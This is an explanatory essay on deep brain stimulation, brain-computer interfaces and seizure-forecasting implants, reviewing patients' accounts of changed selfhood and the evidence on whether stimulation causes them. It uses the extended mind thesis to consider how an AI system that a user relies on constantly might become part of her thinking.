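# Brain Implants and the Sense of Self: What Patients' Experience Suggests for AI That Becomes Part of Its User's Thinking

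## What do these brain devices do, and what is an extended mind?

A brain implant is a device that surgeons place in or on the brain to change its activity or read it. The best established kind is the deep brain stimulator, which sends electrical pulses to a small region far below the surface. Breindl, in *Deep brain stimulation from the shallows*, puts the number of people who have received one for Parkinson's disease at more than 100,000. Doctors implant it to quiet a tremor or loosen stiff limbs, but some patients have also reported feeling more like themselves than they had for years. Others have felt less like themselves or could not tell whether their actions were their own. Ethicists have argued over such reports since the early 2000s. The argument now bears on AI too, because some people use AI systems so constantly that they may come to treat them as part of how they think. Implant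 patients' experience may suggest how that could affect a person.

### Four kinds of device

In deep brain stimulation (DBS), surgeons place thin electrodes at a target deep in the brain and connect them by a cable under the skin to a pulse generator, a battery-powered unit in the chest much like a heart pacemaker. Over several outpatient visits, as the review *Deep Brain Stimulation* describes, a clinician adjusts the strength, width and frequency of the pulses and the choice of contacts on the electrode to find the setting that eases the symptoms most with the fewest side effects. The generator then delivers those pulses continuously, and they block the abnormal nerve signals behind the symptoms, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *BRAIN Initiative Research Leads to FDA Approval of Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation*. The settings stay the same until someone changes them. Usually that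 is the clinician, though *Deep brain stimulation for the treatment of Alzheimer's disease* notes that patients can also do it with an external controller. This is called open-loop stimulation because the device does not adjust itself to the patient's state or activity.

Open-loop DBS is routine medicine for movement disorders. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it for tremor in 1997 and for Parkinson's disease more broadly in 2002. *A Reflection on Movement Disorders Fellowship Training in Deep Brain Stimulation* lists later approvals for dystonia (involuntary muscle contractions) in 2003, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) in 2009 and epilepsy in 2018. The dystonia and OCD approvals were humanitarian exemptions, which cover small patient groups and do not require the maker to prove effectiveness to the usual standard. DBS for depression is still experimental,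 and randomised trials have yet to show a consistent benefit, as a 2026 anatomical study, *The neuroanatomy and connectivity of the ventral striatum and ventral capsule area*, notes in passing. Much of the worry that DBS changes the self concerns mood and motivation, but few people receive it for psychiatric conditions compared with movement disorders.

Closed-loop stimulation, which clinicians also call adaptive or responsive stimulation, adds the ability to record. For Parkinson's disease, it works roughly as follows. The implanted electrodes pick up the local field potential, the combined electrical activity of nearby neurons. The device measures the strength of that activity in the beta band, a range of brain rhythms that includes frequencies of 13 to 20 cycles a second. Long bursts of beta activity are associated with slow, impaired movement. The device raises the current when beta activity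 is above a threshold, lowers it when the activity is below, and then measures again. Each adjustment therefore changes the signal that determines the next one.

A clinician still picks the signal, the threshold and the limits of the current. Monje, Karl and colleagues (2026), in *Advanced Therapeutics in Parkinson's Disease*, cite small studies in which even a slight departure from the right frequency could spoil the effect, and they say no standard protocol exists. The FDA approved the first adaptive system for Parkinson's disease, made by Medtronic, in February 2025. Newronika (2026), a company in Milan, announced in July 2026 that the latest version of its own system had received European certification. But Monje and colleagues describe the treatment's availability as limited and its set-up as time-consuming. The RNS System, a responsive device for epilepsy, detects abnormal brain activity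 and responds with brief pulses. According to NeuroPace's *RNS System Clinical Trials*, the FDA has approved it for adults with focal epilepsy (seizures that begin in one part of the brain) who still have seizures after trying two or more drugs.

Patients in trials of adaptive DBS have generally been able to opt out of the adaptive stimulation. One of the 23 researchers interviewed for *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials* (Muñoz, Kostick and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that patients carry a controller and can return to conventional stimulation at any point. Another imagined a device that would tell the patient what it had detected and what it was about to do, and let the patient overrule it.

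An advisory implant records brain activity and warns the user, but delivers no current. Researchers have tried it in people only for epilepsy. Electrodes record continuously, software estimates how likely a seizure is in the near future, and a unit outside the body shows the estimate to the user, who decides whether to take a drug, sit down or get out of the swimming pool. The implant can affect what happens next only through how the user interprets and acts on the warning. These seizure-warning implants have been used only in research, not in ordinary epilepsy care.

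An advisory implant is a type of brain-computer interface (BCI), a system that records brain activity and turns it into a signal, message or movement. The better-known type turns an intention into output. For example, a user who may be unable to move at all tries to move a hand, and electrodes record the neural activity that goes with the attempt. Software trained on earlier attempts infers which movement the user intended and sends a command to a cursor, a robotic arm or a glove. Speech BCIs work the same way, with words in place of movements. The software can infer the wrong movement or sentence because the recording never contains a finished one.

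Very few people have such a device. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that Neuralink has worked with at least 30 participants and that in November 2026 the FDA allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, the stage before a company applies to sell a device. People with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, may be eligible. The device is still investigational.

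In March 2026, China's regulator became the first to approve a brain-computer interface (BCI) for sale, according to Gong (2026), *World's First BCI Device Registration Approved*. The device is for patients aged 18 to 60 who cannot grasp because of a spinal cord injury in the neck. It helps the user close a hand with a glove, according to Reuters' *China approves market launch of brain-computer interface medical device in world first* (2026). The implant sits outside the membrane that covers the brain, according to *China's Recent Developments and What They Mean for the U.S.* by Paradromics, a competitor. Paradromics is testing a more invasive device that records single neurons and turns intended speech into digital communication, in what it describes as an early feasibility study. Tu's (2026) review of the safety evidence finds that implanted BCIs are only beginning to move into long-term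 and home use, and that studies have small groups of participants, which sometimes overlap.

### Four questions inside one remark

Patients do not sort their remarks into philosophical categories, and researchers do not always do so either. In *Becoming more oneself*, an interview study of people who had DBS for OCD, Sanneke de Haan and colleagues say they use "personality", "self" and "personal identity" interchangeably. Pugh (2020), in *Clarifying the Normative Significance of 'Personality Changes' Following Deep Brain Stimulation*, accepts this in interviews but objects to it in ethical argument, where each word has different consequences. Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, repeats an example of what a doubtful user might ask: "Did I really do that? Is this me?" These are two separate questions, and at least two others are closely related.

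"Am I the same person?" can be a question about numerical identity, meaning whether the person who wakes after surgery is the one who went in, and so still owns the same house and owes the same debts. Some philosophers tie the answer to the living human animal, which DBS leaves in place. Derek Parfit tied it to psychological connections such as memories, intentions and lasting beliefs. On his account, strong connectedness requires at least half the number of connections that hold over every day in the life of nearly every actual person. A stimulator would have to destroy a great many connections to bring anyone below that threshold, and Pugh thinks this is highly unlikely. Patients who say they have become a different person are usually talking about what philosophers call narrative identity, the life story by which people understand who they are, which can be disrupted even when numerical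 identity is preserved.

Whether a trait is authentic, meaning one's own, depends on what one takes a self to be. People who believe in a true self that they have to discover will ask whether the new trait fits it. People who think that one makes oneself will ask how the trait came about and whether its owner endorses it. On either view, change alone does not make a trait inauthentic. Pugh points out that someone whose illness has hidden their self for years may change a great deal in getting that self back.

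The question "Did I do this?" concerns agency, meaning the exercise of one's ability to act. DBS for a movement disorder aims to increase agency. The *sense* of agency, the feeling of being the one who acted, differs from agency itself and can be mistaken. A user might feel responsible for a cursor movement that the software got wrong, or disown one that was entirely theirs.

Autonomy means governing one's own life by one's own values. Someone who hands a wallet to a robber acts intentionally, yet few people would call it self-government. Richter argues that even the victim's quick weighing of the options is a lower grade of autonomy. Richter also criticises Schönau and colleagues, who hold that agency is more basic than autonomy, since a person must be able to act before anyone can ask whether the act was self-governed. Richter argues the reverse, that a bodily event counts as an action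 only if the person can take a stance towards it, and that taking a stance is already a form of autonomy. Much of this seems to be a disagreement about how widely to use the word "autonomy". The narrower use is more helpful for interpreting patients' remarks, because it distinguishes "I did it" from "I would have chosen it".

Pugh mentions compulsive gambling as a side effect that can follow the operation. A man who develops it is still the same person, and he places the bets himself. But the urge may feel foreign to him, and if he cannot resist it, he has lost some control over his own life. So if someone asked whether he is "still himself", he could honestly answer yes or no.

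### Otto's notebook

All of these questions assume that we can tell the person from the device. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued that the skin and skull, the natural place to draw the line, do not determine where the mind ends. They describe someone playing a game like Tetris who has to judge whether a shape fits a slot. The player can rotate the shape in imagination or press a button that rotates it on the screen. In some future, the player might also have a neural implant that rotates it as fast as the button does. The implant seems to be part of the player's thinking. The button performs the same operation, and excluding it because it is outside the head would assume what is in dispute. Clark and Chalmers conclude that if a process would count as thinking inside the head, it also counts as thinking when it happens outside.

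Their best-known example concerns belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and goes there too. Most people would agree that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she called it to mind. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for her. Their extended mind thesis is that things outside the skull can be parts of a person's mind when they play the right role in it. Four features of Otto's case make the notebook's role the right one.

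1. Otto constantly relies on the notebook, and seldom acts without it where it would be relevant.
2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He trusts what he finds there automatically.
4. He consciously accepted the information at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

Clark and Chalmers had doubts about the last of these conditions, since a person can perhaps acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. *Memento's Revenge*, Clark's later reply to critics, uses only the other three and is more explicit that the person should usually trust the contents, without the critical scrutiny they would give another person's opinion. By that standard, Clark counted the notebook as part of the mind but not mobile access to Google. Clark and Chalmers accept that some cases in between will have no definite answer.

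One objection is that Otto's access to his notebook is fragile, since someone could steal it. But a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain, and that possibility doesn't mean she lacks the belief now. The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa argue that marks on paper have meaning only by convention, while brain states have meaning of their own. They also argue that remembering and reading are such different processes that no single science could cover both. Clark answers that people also think with conventional symbols inside the head, as when they picture a Venn diagram, and that the brain's own processes are very mixed. His first reply is fairly strong. Philosophical argument alone can't settle the second point, and the underlying disagreement is whether "mind" names a role or a particular kind of mechanism. Someone who thinks it names a mechanism won't be persuaded by how well Otto's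 notebook works.

The extended mind thesis is narrower than its name suggests, since Clark and Chalmers allow that conscious experience may be determined entirely inside the head. Their test concerns what a thing does in someone's life, so a device need not feel like part of a person to pass, and feeling that way is not enough. They do extend the self along with the mind, describing Otto as a coupling of organism and notebook, and they suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may in some cases be as serious as interfering with the person.

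### Where this leaves alignment

Alignment means making an AI system act according to the intentions, interests or values of those it serves. A system that competently pursues something else is misaligned.

That definition usually assumes a user who wants something and a separate agent that acts for the user, so one can compare the result with the wish. Suppose an AI system meets Clark's three conditions for someone: it is always at hand, it is easy to consult, and she believes it without a second thought. If she arrived at her wish while talking with the system, the wish may be partly the system's work. She has also stopped checking, because the system can only be part of her mind if she trusts it in a way people don't trust another person's opinion. An employer can notice that an assistant keeps steering decisions one way, but it is much harder to notice a similar bias in one's own memory.

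People judge Inga's memory by whether it is accurate and whether anyone has interfered with it, not by whether it obeys her. Those may be better questions to ask about an AI that becomes part of its user's thinking than whether it follows instructions, but they are harder to answer for the AI than for Otto's notebook. Otto wrote his entries himself, whereas an AI system composes its answers afresh, and the company that runs it can change it overnight. The condition it most plainly fails is therefore past endorsement, meaning that the user consciously accepted the information at some earlier time. This is also the condition that Clark and Chalmers were most willing to give up. They asked in passing whether Otto would believe an entry that someone else had slipped into his notebook, but declined to answer.

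## What do patients say has changed in them, and does the stimulation cause it?

Fairly few researchers have asked people with brain implants how the implants changed them. Most of the people interviewed had open-loop DBS, usually for Parkinson's disease and sometimes for OCD. Patients with OCD mostly say that they got themselves back. Patients with Parkinson's disease give a more mixed account, and a few say that they lost themselves. In both groups it is hard to tell how much of the change comes from the stimulation and how much from other things, such as going through brain surgery and then getting better or not.

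### Adrian, Lea and Janet

People with OCD spend much of their day on unwanted thoughts and on acts, such as washing, checking or counting, that they feel driven to repeat. The 18 people whom de Haan and colleagues interviewed for *Becoming more oneself* had lived with it for years, many since their youth, and neither drugs nor cognitive behavioural therapy had helped them enough. Surgeons in Amsterdam had implanted electrodes in their nucleus accumbens, a brain structure involved in processing reward. When they were interviewed, between six months and more than seven years after the operation, 11 of the 18 were responding to the treatment.

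De Haan asked the patients whether they felt, thought or acted differently and whether they had changed as a person, and let them decide what that meant. Thirteen said they had become more themselves, four said they had not changed, and one woman said she had become less herself. The question was ambiguous. One person would say they had changed completely, into who they really were, while another would say they hadn't changed at all, because this was who they had always been. De Haan and colleagues counted both as "more myself", which seems right, though it means some of the 13 gave opposite answers.

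A woman given the pseudonym Lea said that her compulsions used to stand in front of her and that she now stood in front of them, though she still had them. She found the change a bit unnerving, because she had put herself away for so many years that she had to find out who she was. Peter (also a pseudonym) insisted that he had not changed, because his convictions were the same. But after decades of making excuses, he heard himself accept an invitation and thought, "Is that me?"

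De Haan and colleagues explain such answers by separating how people behave from what they believe and value. Most of the people they spoke to had kept their opinions but now said them out loud. Whether that counts as becoming a different person depends on whether someone means a change in behavior or a change in beliefs and values.

The most dramatic case is a man referred to as Adrian, whose OCD began when he was 13 and lasted 45 or 50 years. A few minutes after the stimulation was turned on, someone asked him whether he had noticed that he was completely different, and after thinking about it, he agreed. He estimates that he has lost about 95% of his compulsions. He calls himself Adrian-1 before the operation and Adrian-2 since. Adrian-1 listened mainly to the music of his youth, the Rolling Stones and the Beatles, but Adrian-2 somehow came to listen to Johnny Cash.

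Adrian thinks he is now the man he would have been without OCD, partly because he does things his father used to do. His wife is glad he suffers less, but feels he is not the man she married. He talks to strangers in shops and misses the signs that he is annoying people. Among friends he goes on about the latest DBS research and hardly asks about their lives. The couple tried other settings, but the compulsions came back at once, so they had to choose between the illness and the strain on the marriage.

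Adrian's change in musical taste is the weakest evidence that the stimulation affected him, since people's tastes change and he already liked music. The timing is stronger evidence, because he changed within minutes and his compulsions returned as soon as the settings changed. The current must therefore have caused at least part of what happened to him.

Other patients felt that something foreign had appeared in them. One woman suddenly wanted sex far more often than before, and said it was as if someone standing next to her had the desire. After she and her therapist found better stimulation settings, she said, "now it's me again". She is also the patient who felt less herself overall, because she had become short-tempered. A therapist who had known her since she was 15 told her that this had not been part of her before.

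A patient can dislike a change and still see it as part of who she is. One woman, given the pseudonym Janet, lost friends after the operation because she had begun to speak her mind. She could no longer concentrate on a magazine, let alone a book, and she took less interest in other people, which bothered her. Yet she thought this was who she was, and that OCD had made her adjust so much to others.

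The proportion of 13 out of 18 can't be generalized to all OCD patients, because de Haan and colleagues chose people to get the widest possible range of experiences, and therapists sometimes recommended patients who had unusual stories or told them well. All the interviews took place after the operation. Nine patients decided whether a change was really theirs by comparing themselves with who they had been before OCD, which was the most common method. A man who fell ill at 13 would have to compare his adult self with himself as a child.

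### Estrangement in Parkinson's disease

People with Parkinson's disease can usually remember being adults before they had it, but the disease keeps getting worse after the operation. In *I Miss Being Me* (2017), Gilbert, Goddard and colleagues report interviews with 17 Australians who had received DBS for Parkinson's between one and six years earlier. They looked for self-estrangement, the feeling after an intervention that you are no longer yourself or no longer recognise yourself. Eight patients had felt it to some degree, often in episodes.

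They call it deteriorative when it comes with a loss of control. Their clearest example is a woman who developed mania after the operation and attempted suicide. She could not hold back her anger and changed her mind so often that her children said they didn't recognise her. Her family told her they grieved for the old her. She said she knew who she was now, but "it's not the me that went into the surgery".

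In restorative estrangement, the patient gets strength or freedom back, and the return itself distorts their sense of who they are or what they can do. One woman felt 15 years younger, tried to move a pool table, ruptured a disc in her back and spent two months in a wheelchair. Another set out to walk to where her husband was, which would have taken her days. She knew at the time that she wasn't herself, and because she also knew that her stimulation had gone up that day, she knew that someone could fix it. A man said that DBS had returned him almost to the person he was before, but during bouts of uncontrollable emotion he felt that his true self was far behind him.

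Patients do not divide cleanly between the two labels. The woman with mania also walked ten kilometres to an appointment nine days after brain surgery, and on the way she bought a backless dress that was quite unlike her. Gilbert and colleagues say that restorative estrangement was more common, but they give no counts. Some of what they call restorative looks like overconfidence, which a person can have without doubting who they are.

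They put most weight on a link between how patients saw their illness before the operation and whether they felt estranged afterwards. Four people did not regard Parkinson's disease as an intrusion on their lives, and none of them felt estranged. One of them said that the disease was part of him and that nobody could separate him from it. Of the 13 who did regard it as an intrusion, eight felt estranged, and the other five gave answers too unclear to classify.

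Gilbert and colleagues call this a strong correlation, which somewhat overstates the evidence from 17 patients. If eight of the 17 had become estranged at random, any given group of four would have included no cases about one time in 19. The patients also described their old attitude to the illness in the same interview as their present state, so those who felt estranged might well have remembered the illness as worse than it was. The link is still plausible, because someone whom illness has cut off from work and other people has more of their former life to rebuild than someone who had made peace with it.

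Some patients had felt estranged even though they either hardly noticed the device or spoke of it as their own. The man who felt that he had left his true self behind, for example, also said, "I charged myself up this morning". Most of the patients regarded the device in one of these two ways, but the woman with mania hated hers and wished she could pull it out.

### Asking before the operation as well as after

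All these people were describing an earlier self from memory. Thomson and five colleagues (2020) avoided that problem by interviewing 11 people with Parkinson's disease in and around Melbourne about two weeks before surgery, and nine of them again about nine months after it. Each time they also interviewed a carer separately, usually the patient's husband or wife.

In the first round, before surgery, the researchers learned how much patients had already changed. "He's definitely not the man I married", one carer said. Adrian's wife felt almost the same, but this man had no electrodes in his brain yet. His wife was talking about compulsive behaviour that had come with Parkinson's disease or the drugs for it. Another patient had gone through a psychosis caused by the medication and had frightened a spouse of many years. If the researchers had met these couples only after surgery, they might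 easily have attributed these changes to DBS.

Nine months after the operation, several patients felt that their old self was back, and their carers agreed. All of these patients had responded well to the treatment. Four of the nine patients were in better spirits, but five were angrier or more irritable, three were more impulsive or impatient, and three had withdrawn from other people. One patient could compare life with and without the device because an infection forced surgeons to remove it. The patient said that with the device "it was the old me", and described having more energy and not needing to plan the day around the hours when the drugs wore off.

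Interviewing people before and after surgery also revealed a change without relying on anyone's memory. Before surgery, the chairman of a local committee said he was happy to sit back and let the members decide. Afterwards, he was a little embarrassed to tell the interviewer that he pressed them to make up their minds and overrode them when they said no.

People's answers depended a good deal on the question. They talked easily about changes in personality. When the interviewer asked whether they felt like themselves, they hesitated and had little to say, but most said yes. None of the nine thought DBS had changed them fundamentally. Thomson's group also found that relations between patients and carers stayed much the same, whereas Agid and colleagues (2006) reported that 65% of their patients with partners had a marital crisis within two years of surgery. But nine couples are too few to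 overturn that finding, and nine months may be too soon to tell.

Spagnolo and Spitale (2025), in *A Mixed-methods Study of Deep Brain Stimulation's Temporal Impact on Parkinson's Disease*, looked at longer periods. They used interviews that researchers in Switzerland had recorded between 2018 and 2020 to compare six people who had had DBS for one or two years, six for three to six years, and six for seven to ten years. Newer patients remembered euphoria after the surgery. One said it had been like a new life, but had also noticed something depressive that had not been there before. Another had been irritable and belligerent. After three to six years, some felt the benefit fading, though they still had more control over the disease than drugs alone had given them. One long-term DBS patient said, "I haven't changed, but my body has".

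In all three groups, patients were mostly satisfied with the treatment and attributed the changes they noticed in themselves to the disease. This is only somewhat reassuring, because Spagnolo and Spitale compared different people instead of following the same people over time, so they can't show that anyone's feelings about the device changed. The later groups would also be missing anyone who did badly and had the device removed early. In addition, the paper quotes patients 12 and 27 as members of one group in one place and of another group elsewhere, which is a problem when each group has only six members.

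### Is it the current?

If someone really has changed since the operation, the stimulation may have acted directly on their mood or drive. It may instead have eased their symptoms, and they may have changed because they then lived differently. Something else that happened around the same time may also have caused the change.

Recovery explains much of the change. Someone no longer ruled by compulsions has free time and can go to birthday parties, and going back to work brings company and a daily rhythm. De Haan and colleagues suggest that any treatment that reduced anxiety as much might have had many of the same effects. Consistent with this, the one patient in their study who noticed no change in himself had also benefited least, and only those of Thomson's patients who did well regained their old selves.

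But a change that comes through recovery is still an effect of the stimulation, only a less direct one. For example, the electrode might reduce a man's compulsions, and he might then discover that he is sociable. Recovery does count against the more alarming idea that the current directly changes a person's character. It doesn't explain a quick temper, though, or a sexual appetite that seems to belong to somebody else.

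A person's life doesn't necessarily improve in step with their symptoms, either. Hemendinger, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Numbers*, compared symptom scores with quality of life in eight people in Colorado who had DBS for OCD, over periods of roughly three to nine years. In six of them, quality of life rose as symptoms fell, but the link was statistically significant in only two. Many of the ten patients they interviewed still struggled with friendships or with the move to living on their own. The researchers asked about quality of life, not the self, so their results show only that symptom relief and quality of life can be loosely linked.

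Medication is a serious alternative explanation for these changes in Parkinson's disease. Doctors typically reduce the dopamine drugs after DBS, and those drugs can change behaviour by themselves. Gilbert and colleagues cite an estimate that almost 17% of patients who take dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate dopamine, develop compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or sexual behaviour. This behaviour tends to begin soon after the patient starts the drug or raises the dose, and often stops when the patient stops taking it. A lower dose may therefore explain why a patient becomes calmer after surgery, or flat and withdrawn.

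Many OCD patients get therapy alongside the stimulation. In Amsterdam, cognitive behavioural therapy was a standard part of the treatment, and de Haan and colleagues think the combination works better than stimulation alone. One patient who felt more like the boy he used to be insisted that DBS alone had not caused the change. He was also having therapy for distressing memories, and said he was using it to clean up his whole past.

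Parkinson's disease itself also keeps changing people. One of Thomson's patients blamed DBS for a quicker temper because the change was abrupt, whereas new effects of the disease had always taken months to develop. A carer who described a similar change was less sure that DBS was the cause, because another placid man the carer had known with Parkinson's also became exasperated. Patients were more likely than carers to blame the stimulation.

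The patient's argument from speed proves less than it seems to, because some of the strangeness that people report may come from how fast the change happened rather than from what changed. Once clinicians have found good settings, DBS usually acts much faster than other treatments, so patients and their families have less time to get used to the result. If a man became talkative over five years, his wife might think he had become less shy, but if it took an afternoon, she might wonder whether he was still the same person.

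Patients may also change because they expect to, having had an exceptional operation and with a team of specialists watching them closely. Researchers can measure some of this effect by implanting electrodes in everyone but leaving the current off in some patients, which is called sham stimulation. De Haan and colleagues describe two such trials in people with severe depression. In one, 3 of 15 patients responded after 16 weeks of real stimulation, and 2 of 14 responded to the sham. In the other, researchers found a significant difference between real and sham stimulation in 16 patients, and 40% of all 25 participants responded. These figures are about depression, so they don't show whether anyone on sham stimulation came to feel more like themselves. If some did, a patient's feeling more like themselves would be poor evidence that the current caused it.

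### The patients with pumps

Another way to test whether the current causes these changes is to compare patients who have DBS with patients who have an equally demanding treatment without it. Some people with advanced Parkinson's disease get a pump that delivers levodopa, the standard dopamine drug, into the intestine as a gel throughout the day. In *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues (2025) studied 17 patients with DBS and 15 with a levodopa pump. Each patient, and separately a close relative, looked back and marked whether each of the 44 items in the Big Five Inventory, a standard personality questionnaire, had increased, decreased or stayed the same in the patient since treatment began.

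Of the 17 DBS patients, 12 said they had become less extraverted, 11 less conscientious and 11 more neurotic, which in this questionnaire means more anxious and emotionally unstable. Of the 15 pump patients, 10 said they had become less conscientious and 8 more neurotic. Relatives largely agreed, though more of them reported increased neuroticism (14 of 17 in the DBS group and 11 of 15 in the pump group). The DBS patients and their relatives disagreed about agreeableness. Eight patients thought they had become more agreeable, but seven relatives thought the patient had become less so, according to the results section. The abstract gives that number as four.

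Scharfenort and colleagues warn against comparing the two groups at all, so these results don't rule out an effect of the electrode. Patients were not randomly assigned to their treatments, and the DBS patients had had their device for a median of four years, compared with half a year for the pump patients. The scoring also makes change easy to find, because a patient who marked even one of the eight neuroticism items as increased and left the rest unchanged counted as more neurotic. The pump is not a neutral comparison either, since levodopa also acts on the brain. And without a group of patients who had neither device, nobody can say how much of the reported change the disease would have caused by itself.

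The comparison does show that patients and their families can notice a change of personality after a new treatment for Parkinson's disease even when the patient has no electrode. So the fact that a change followed DBS does not show that DBS caused it.

The evidence that stimulation causes these changes is stronger in patients who changed when someone adjusted the settings. Adrian's compulsions returned at once, and the woman with the foreign desire felt like herself again. One of Thomson's patients talked without stopping after the operation and rang people up to say that he would collect them in ten minutes. This behaviour stopped when the neurologist adjusted the stimulation. The carer was relieved, but said the patient found the change terrible, like coming off a drug, because he had felt great. Gilbert and colleagues accept that in some published cases a patient's mania or impulsiveness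 ended when the stimulation did, although they argue that DBS alone has not been shown to cause estrangement.

These reversals are imperfect tests, because everyone involved knew that the settings had changed. But they are quick, they involve particular behaviour, and several teams have reported them, so it is hard to doubt that stimulation can produce states such as mania, reckless energy or a surge of desire. The slower feeling of having become more or less oneself over several years is much harder to attribute to stimulation. Switching the device off would not settle the question, because DBS may alter the connections between brain cells in lasting ways, as Gilbert and colleagues point out. A change caused by stimulation could therefore persist without it.

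### A debate larger than its evidence

Philosophers had already based many arguments on these reports when there were still few of them. Gilbert and colleagues listed 17 accounts of what DBS does to the self, one for each patient they interviewed, and noted that most of the philosophical discussion did not rest on first-hand studies. They complained that many writers assumed the operation caused whatever followed it. One of their examples is Witt and colleagues' (2013) statement that the risk of "becoming another person following surgery is alarming".

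Gilbert took this further with John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen in a 2018 article that called the belief that DBS causes personality changes a bubble. They argued that ethicists had exaggerated the effects of DBS on personality, identity, agency, authenticity, autonomy and the self. Shaw, Pyreddy and colleagues (2025) set out the sceptics' case in more detail in *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*. The sceptics argue that influential texts rely on a handful of interview studies and misread them, mistaking difficulty returning to ordinary life for a change of personality. They also argue that these texts do too little to rule out the disease, the medication and earlier psychiatric illness as causes. Thomson worries that alarming talk may also frighten people away from an operation that would help them.

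Some of the patient research supports the sceptics. Kubu and colleagues (2019), whose preliminary findings Thomson reports, found that people with Parkinson's disease described large, mostly unwelcome changes from the illness, and fewer, mostly welcome ones after DBS. Mosley and colleagues interviewed ten patients chosen because they had suffered severe psychiatric side effects. Even these patients did not say that their identity had changed, and they appeared to have worked the episode into the story of their lives.

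Shaw and colleagues also reply to the sceptics that a shortage of good evidence for such changes does not show that they don't happen. Patients often say they can't tell whether their improved self is authentic or induced by the device. But some of the evidence of change does not rest on how people feel about themselves. De Haan and colleagues cite a study of 40 people with Parkinson's disease who had become more impulsive and more self-centred three months after surgery. Relatives also noticed the changes, but the patients did not report them, which raises the question of whether patients can judge how they have changed. Thomson adds that patients who agree to interviews before a routine operation will mostly have a routine outcome, so mild results from nine of them do not count against the severe cases that other doctors have described.

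The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. The sceptics are right that nobody knows how common these changes are, and that writers have blamed the stimulation too readily. But neither point helps the woman who told Gilbert's team that she could no longer be the real her. For a patient like her, the cause matters mainly because it determines what to do next. If the stimulation is responsible, a clinician can try other settings. De Haan and colleagues object to treating every such change as something the patient must learn to live with, because sometimes the device needs adjusting.

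The argument rests on little evidence. Shaw and colleagues searched for publications from 2014 to 2024 that discuss the ethics of DBS and related treatments for neuropsychiatric disorders. Of the 77 they kept, 65 were reviews, commentaries and other opinion pieces, 10 were interview studies, and 2 contained original quantitative data. They left out studies that did not discuss ethics, so there are more interview studies than these 10. Starke, Basaran Akmazoglu and colleagues (2024), in *Qualitative studies involving users of clinical neurotechnology*, searched for interview studies and found 36 up to January 2022, 26 of them on DBS. Nineteen were about Parkinson's disease, and only four each were about OCD and depression, the conditions in which a change of self is most likely to be part of the treatment.

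The number of studies also overstates the number of people, because some studies share patients. Two of the 36 are by de Haan and colleagues and cover the same 18 patients, and a later study by Spagnolo and Spitale used interviews that one of the 36 had already drawn on. All 36 studies came from Western countries, and none followed its participants for more than a year. Most of the researchers were interested in whether the technology was practical to use, and Starke and colleagues conclude that they had rather neglected identity, agency and how people see themselves. Research on closed-loop devices that use AI had barely begun. Starke and colleagues cite two studies of them, one of which involved six people with epilepsy whose implants warned them of seizures.

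## What happens when a device comes to feel like part of the person?

The six people with epilepsy had taken part in the first human trial of an implant that forecast seizures. One of them later said that the device had become her, a closer bond than any of the DBS patients described. Because the implant was advisory and never stimulated the brain, any effect it had on her sense of self came from the information it gave her.

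### How the implant worked

NeuroVista, a Seattle company, developed the implant, and three epilepsy centres in Melbourne tested it. *The Dynamics of the Epileptic Brain Reveal Long-Memory Processes*, an analysis of the trial's recordings, reports that 17 people enrolled and two of them chose other treatments before surgery. The remaining 15 were nine men and six women aged 20 to 62. Drugs had not controlled their epilepsy, and they reported between 2 and 12 seizures a month.

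Surgeons laid 16 electrodes on the surface of the brain and ran wires under the skin to a unit below the collarbone, which sent the recordings wirelessly to a handheld device. According to Christine Kenneally's New Yorker article *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* (2021), the researchers almost abandoned the trial early on because the recordings looked like neither normal brain activity nor epilepsy. They later realised that the brain was reacting to the surgery. After a couple of months the disturbance settled, and the team could start tuning an algorithm to each person's signals. For one woman, the tuning took perhaps half a dozen seizures. From then on, a red light and a beep on her handheld device warned her of a seizure, usually about 15 minutes ahead. The first warning came while she was at the hairdresser, and she had time to go home and get into bed.

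This device delivered no current, but even specialists have misdescribed it. In *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation*, a review of why implants come out, Vooijs and colleagues (2025) write that it gave stimulation to prevent the seizure. The philosopher Frederic Gilbert and the doctors who interviewed the patients with him call it a closed-loop device, but only the patient's own decisions closed the loop. The mistake matters because it could lead readers to attribute the patients' feelings to stimulation. The surgery did disturb their brains for a while, but the disturbance faded within months, so it is a poor explanation for feelings that lasted for years.

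Kenneally reports that the forecasts were remarkably effective for three of the ten people who completed the trial.

### Six patients

*Embodiment and Estrangement* (Gilbert, Cook and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with six of the 15 patients, five in person and one by email. Four of the six said the implant had given them more confidence or control. Patient 1 went back to activities such as cricket and did not think the device had changed him as a person. Patients 2 and 5 also felt more confident, but Patient 5 said nothing about the self. Patient 4 ignored the signals and "just kept on doing my own thing".

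Patient 6 had hated her epilepsy, which had brought her teasing and depression. She said the device was like an alien at first, but she grew into it until it was like a teddy bear that stayed beside her at night and followed her to the shower. She slept better, worried less, and could safely bake and take a bath. She said of the device, "It was me, it became me", and that with it she had found herself.

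Patient 3 had had seizures since she was 16 and had pretended they didn't exist. Her unit was "always beeping and always red", which made her feel she had no control over what she was going to do. Before the implant, she had felt strange only during a seizure, but now she felt strange all the time. She became depressed, and recognised the feeling because she had been depressed before.

Gilbert and colleagues describe both women in the terms Gilbert had used for DBS patients. They call Patient 3's self-estrangement deteriorative because she lost her sense of control, and Patient 6's restorative because her belief that nothing could stop her may have been a distorted view of what she could do. Self-estrangement seems the wrong label for Patient 6. She believed that she could bath safely, and she probably could, since she had a reliable warning before each seizure. Nobody reports that she overreached,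 as the DBS patient with the pool table did. If someone says that she has found herself, and her new confidence is justified, it is hard to see what she is estranged from.

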